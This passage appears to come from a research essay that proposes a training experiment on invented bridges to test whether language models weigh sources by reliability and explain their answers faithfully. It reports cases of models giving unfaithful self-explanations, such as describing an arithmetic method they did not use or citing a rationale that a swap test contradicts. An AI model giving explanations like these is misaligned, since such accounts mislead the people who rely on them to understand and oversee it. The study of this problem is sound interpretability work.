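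A model can describe a method it didn't use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the total while another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own method of doing it. It could likewise have learned to describe how careful readers weigh sources without learning to weigh them that way.

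### Some explanations are informative

It would be a mistake to conclude that explanations are worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other models then predict its judgement of a similar patient, with and without reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

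(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of the 30 percentage points that were missing, so the score is 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

However, 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

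*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This is encouraging, but larger models may just be better at guessing which edits would change any model's answer.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent for an experiment on sources. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had five random preferences, from −100 to 100, for features such as ceiling height. The training text included the characters' choices but not these numbers. The researchers then estimated each preference from the models' new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models how much each feature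 mattered.

The reported and estimated preferences correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Training on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

In a similar test, researchers could ask a model how much weight it gives to a register or a blog. This test would be harder to pass, because the model would have to work out the right weights from the sources' records instead of copying someone's choices. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspected, and Song and colleagues' objection to the risk-seeking models applies here too.

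### A training experiment with known causes

To judge whether a model's explanation of its answer is correct, researchers need to know what influenced the answer. They could control this by further training a model on documents about invented bridges, each made of either steel or stone.

Each document would begin with an invented source's name and state what one bridge is made of. For most bridges, other documents would indirectly show the true material, such as a bill for rust-proof paint or a mason's repair notes. The model could learn from these how often each source is right. For the remaining bridges, one source would say steel and several others stone, or the reverse, and nothing else in the text would show which was right.

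After training, the researchers would ask the model whether a magnet would stick to a disputed bridge. The question names no source, and the new text never mentions magnets. As in the tag experiment, the model would have to combine what it had learned with what it already knew, rather than just repeat a sentence from the text.

The researchers would vary five things separately:

- The lone source's reliability is 95%, 80% or 60%.
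- Between one and twelve statements oppose it, all from sources that are right 60% of the time.
- The opposing sources either make their errors independently or all copy one of their number.
- The lone source writes in a formal or a chatty style, and its opponents are always chatty.
- Other documents say that the lone source has a million readers or a few hundred, and its opponents always have a few hundred.

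Every source should publish the same number of statements, so that a popular source isn't also a more frequent one. Researchers would also need to reassign the sources' names at random for each training run, in case one name sounds trustworthy.

The model could detect copying by comparing the sources' records. Two independent sources that are each right 60% of the time agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of yes-or-no questions, while copies always agree. The disputed bridges should therefore make up only a small part of the text, because otherwise the supposedly independent sources would agree so often that they looked like copies.

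The design is factorial, meaning that it includes every combination of settings. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of dispute, each with twelve possible numbers of opponents, which makes 288 combinations. With ten bridges for each combination, the experiment needs 2,880 disputed bridges.

### Where would the answer flip?

The most useful measure is the flip point, the smallest number of opposing statements at which the model favours the other answer. A model that only counts statements is undecided when one source opposes another, and flips at two however reliable the lone source is. For an ideal weigher facing independent opponents, the odds formula for one good source against several poor ones puts the flip point at the first whole number above

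ln[r / (1 − r)] / ln(0.6 / 0.4),

where r is the lone source's reliability. This expression is 7.3 for a source that is right 95% of the time and 3.4 for one that is right 80% of the time, so the answer flips at eight and four. For a source that is right 60% of the time, the expression is exactly 1, so the answer flips at two, as it does for a counter.

The table compares four kinds of model. For illustration, we assume that a model with a style preference gives one formal statement the same weight as three chatty ones, and that a model with a popularity preference gives one statement from a popular source the same weight as three from obscure sources.

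| Lone source | Opponents | Frequency matching | Style preference | Popularity preference | Reliability-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% reliable, chatty, obscure | Independent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 80% reliable, chatty, obscure | Independent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 60% reliable, chatty, obscure | Independent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 60% reliable, formal, obscure | Independent | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 60% reliable, chatty, popular | Independent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
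| 95% reliable, formal, popular | Independent | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 95% reliable, chatty, obscure | Copies of one source | 2 | 2 | 2 | Never |

A single flip point can't identify the rule a model is using. A flip at four could come from weighting a source by its 80% accuracy, or from a preference for formal or popular sources. To separate these explanations, an experiment must vary only reliability. Such comparisons are rare on the web, where reliable sources also tend to be formal and well known.

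Flip points have an advantage over probabilities because post-training can make a model more or less confident across the board without changing which answer is more likely. Having only two possible answers also helps, because with more, the researchers would need something like the aggregate share.

### Reading the results

Real models won't match these numbers exactly. Flip points of five, three and two for the three levels of reliability would still show source-weighting, only weaker than ideal. We would expect them if the model treated sources that are right 95% and 80% of the time as if they were right 85% and 70% of the time. A model that flipped at eight whether the opposing sources were independent or copies would be weighing sources but failing to notice the copying.

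Later flip points for formal sources could also occur because the model learns formal text more easily, as in the newspaper experiment. To check for this, the researchers should compare how well the model recalls undisputed claims in each style.

If the answer flipped at two in every row, the model might be matching frequencies, or might not have learned the sources' track records. The researchers could ask it which of two sources is more often right. A correct reply would show that the model recognises the better source without giving it more weight. An incorrect reply would be harder to interpret, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results suggest that a source can affect what a model learns in ways the model cannot report.

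Even a success would show only that a model can learn to weigh sources when they have consistent names and clear records, not that it learns to do so from the messier sources in ordinary pretraining.

### Authority and persuasive writing

Style includes how formal a text is, and also whether it gives confident details or describes a careful method, as the analyst's claim did in Pradhan and Goley's workplace threads. These features can also make a claim more persuasive.

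*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey from November 2026, proposes separating a source's authority from how persuasively its claim is written. Researchers would also vary the dates, the independence of the sources and the instructions, while keeping the possible answers the same. They would then count how often a model changes its answer when the evidence warrants a change, and how often it does so in matched cases where the evidence does not.

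Prompting the trained model is an easy way to test for source-weighting. Suppose the model answers that a bridge is steel, and the prompt contains a document that says it is stone. The experimenter can vary whether the source is right 95% or 60% of the time, and whether the document is a bare statement or a persuasive paragraph. In an invented example, one model changes its answer for 80% of documents from the good source and 70% from the poor one, and another for 60% and 5%. The first model accepts more corrections from the good source, but the second is much better at telling the sources apart.

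The survey also reports that keeping source labels in one search-based system raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another. Labels alone may therefore do little if the model hasn't learned to use them.

### Do the answer and the explanation move together?

This part of the experiment needs a post-trained model, since the model must be able to discuss its answers. The researchers should first collect answers without asking for reasons, because asking for an explanation can itself affect the answer (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

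A model that explains an answer it has just given may just be producing reasons that fit that answer. The researchers should therefore also ask, in separate conversations, how much weight the model gives to each source. They should word the question in several ways, because *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing the framing could change what models said about their own state even when that state stayed the same. They should always allow the model to answer "I can't tell."

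The main test would use two copies of the same model. In one copy's training text, source A is right 95% of the time and source B 60%. In the other copy's text, these accuracy rates are swapped. Both texts contain the same statements about the disputed bridges.

| | Explanation changes to match the record | Explanation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer changes** | The explanation follows the cause, or the record affects the two separately | The source affects the answer, but the explanation misses this |
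| **Answer stays the same** | The explanation may credit an influence that the record didn't have | If the explanation credits the source's record, it is probably invented |

The researchers should compare probabilities as well as answers, because a record can make a model less sure without changing its answer.

Cases where the most reliable source should be outvoted are especially informative. If a source that is right 95% of the time disagrees with twelve independent sources, an ideal model would side with the twelve, and a faithful explanation would mention how many separate sources agreed. If a model always says it trusted the most reliable source, its explanation would be wrong in these cases, even if it had been right in others.

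*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that training can make explanations follow behaviour. Qwen3-8B was trained to predict how its answers would change without part of the prompt, such as a hint. The training examples described the model's earlier behaviour, and a penalty discouraged that behaviour from changing, but it still shifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on requests it might refuse.

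The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty. The cue was also visible in the prompt, whereas the bridge model would have to report the influence of a source that appeared only in its training data.

### Decoys and swapped names

A false clue can reveal an invented justification more directly. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of using it as a pendulum. Before that, some had seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that didn't help anyone. These people all said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

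For the bridge experiment, a similar decoy might be the phrase "checked by a senior editor", attached to claims at random, regardless of accuracy. The researchers would first confirm that the phrase doesn't affect the model's answers. Any explanation that cited the editor's check would then be a confabulation. An explanation that ignored the decoy would be weaker evidence, because the model might not treat an editor's check as a plausible reason.

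When both statements are in the prompt, the researchers could also swap the sources' names without changing the text. If the model's answer switches to the other statement, the model is responding to the sources. If the answer stays the same, wording or position is a better explanation, and if the model's stated reason is still trust in the source, that reason is probably invented.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used edits like this to investigate thousands of unexpected replies. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had been causing it.

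Swapping names in the prompt reveals little about a claim the model learned in training, since the magnet question contains no source name. Testing such a claim would require training another copy of the model with the names swapped in its training data.

### Changing the model's internal activity

If an explanation draws on the process that produced the answer, changing that process should affect both the answer and the explanation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses this as its test of a faithful self-report, requiring that the decision and the report share part of their computation.

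Guo and colleagues tried this by copying internal activity between prompts. Changes that affected the model's answer also tended to affect its explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 across the places they tested, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The researchers take the higher figure as evidence that the answer and the explanation use the same internal activity.

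For sources in the prompt, the corresponding test would weaken or strengthen the direction that represents a source's reliability. If the answer changed but the model still credited the source just as strongly in its explanation, the explanation probably didn't depend on that information. If both changed, they would share a cause, though the explanation could still describe it badly. This test also needs a random change of the same size for comparison.

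This test won't work if training gave the model only a stronger memory of a claim, because the model then has no representation of the source to change.

Reading a network's activity may not be enough. Karvonen and colleagues gave a second model three tools that describe what a network is representing, and asked it to predict which edits would change the network's reply. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions often included both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them.

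### Could an outsider explain the answer equally well?

The comparison with a second model, which tests for privileged access, also works for explanations. The second model sees only the question and answer, and researchers compare how well each model's explanations predict the first model's behaviour.

Nisbett and Wilson made a similar comparison with people. Students read part of a novel, either with or without a passage about a messy crib, and the two groups rated the emotional impact almost the same. Yet 86% of those who saw the passage said it had increased the impact. When the other students were later shown the passage, they predicted much the same effect as the first group had reported. Both groups were apparently relying on the same mistaken idea of what moves a reader.

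Results for language models conflict. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what parts of Llama-3.1-8B represent. On features not seen in training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2% and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3%. But Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0%, so much of the advantage seems to come from resembling the model being explained.

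The bridge experiment offers a stricter comparison because its two copies differ only in what they learned about the sources. Researchers could ask each copy to explain both its own answers and the other copy's. If each predicted its own flip points better than the other's, neither general knowledge nor a similar design would explain the difference. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an even stricter standard, proposed by Song and colleagues, under which a model must beat any outside method that needs no more computing power.

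If an outsider did equally well, the original explanation could still be true. A person who says they took an umbrella because it was raining is probably right, even though anyone could have guessed that reason.

### What exists and what the rest would cost

Researchers have already tried many parts of the training experiment. Between them, the tag and newspaper experiments varied the sources' records and style. Schuster and colleagues varied repetition and the number of sources, but only in prompts. A language model could write the documents cheaply, as GPT-4o did for *The SMeL Test*.

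Nobody appears to have combined these parts in one training run, varied popularity or copying in that run, or tested whether the model could then explain its answers. Researchers have mostly applied existing explanation methods to hints, personal preferences and other influences rather than to sources whose reliability a model had to learn.

A small version of the experiment should need little compute. Suppose the training text covers 30,000 bridges, each with documents from five sources and one more that confirms the bridge's material, plus the 2,880 disputed bridges. At about 30 tokens per document, that comes to roughly six million tokens.

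Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* uses a standard run of 5,000 steps, each with 32 passages of 256 tokens, for a total of 41 million tokens. A run that long would cover the bridge documents about seven times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with three billion parameters would need about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would take around two hours and cost about $6 if a processor costs $3 an hour.

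Ten assignments of names, two versions of the records and four random starts would require 80 runs and cost about $500, not counting failed attempts. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that one of their investigations, with five to fifteen edits, costs $1 to $2, so 500 investigations of the model's explanations would add $500 to $1,000. The researchers' time would probably cost far more than the computing.

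Testing this in pretraining is more expensive. The researchers would have to mix the invented documents into ordinary web text, so that the model saw them only a few times. On the same assumptions, training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would cost about $5,000. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would cost about $350,000, and comparing two opposite sets of records would double that. Many university groups could afford the smaller version, which would show whether the effect survives when the invented sources make up only a tiny part of the training text.
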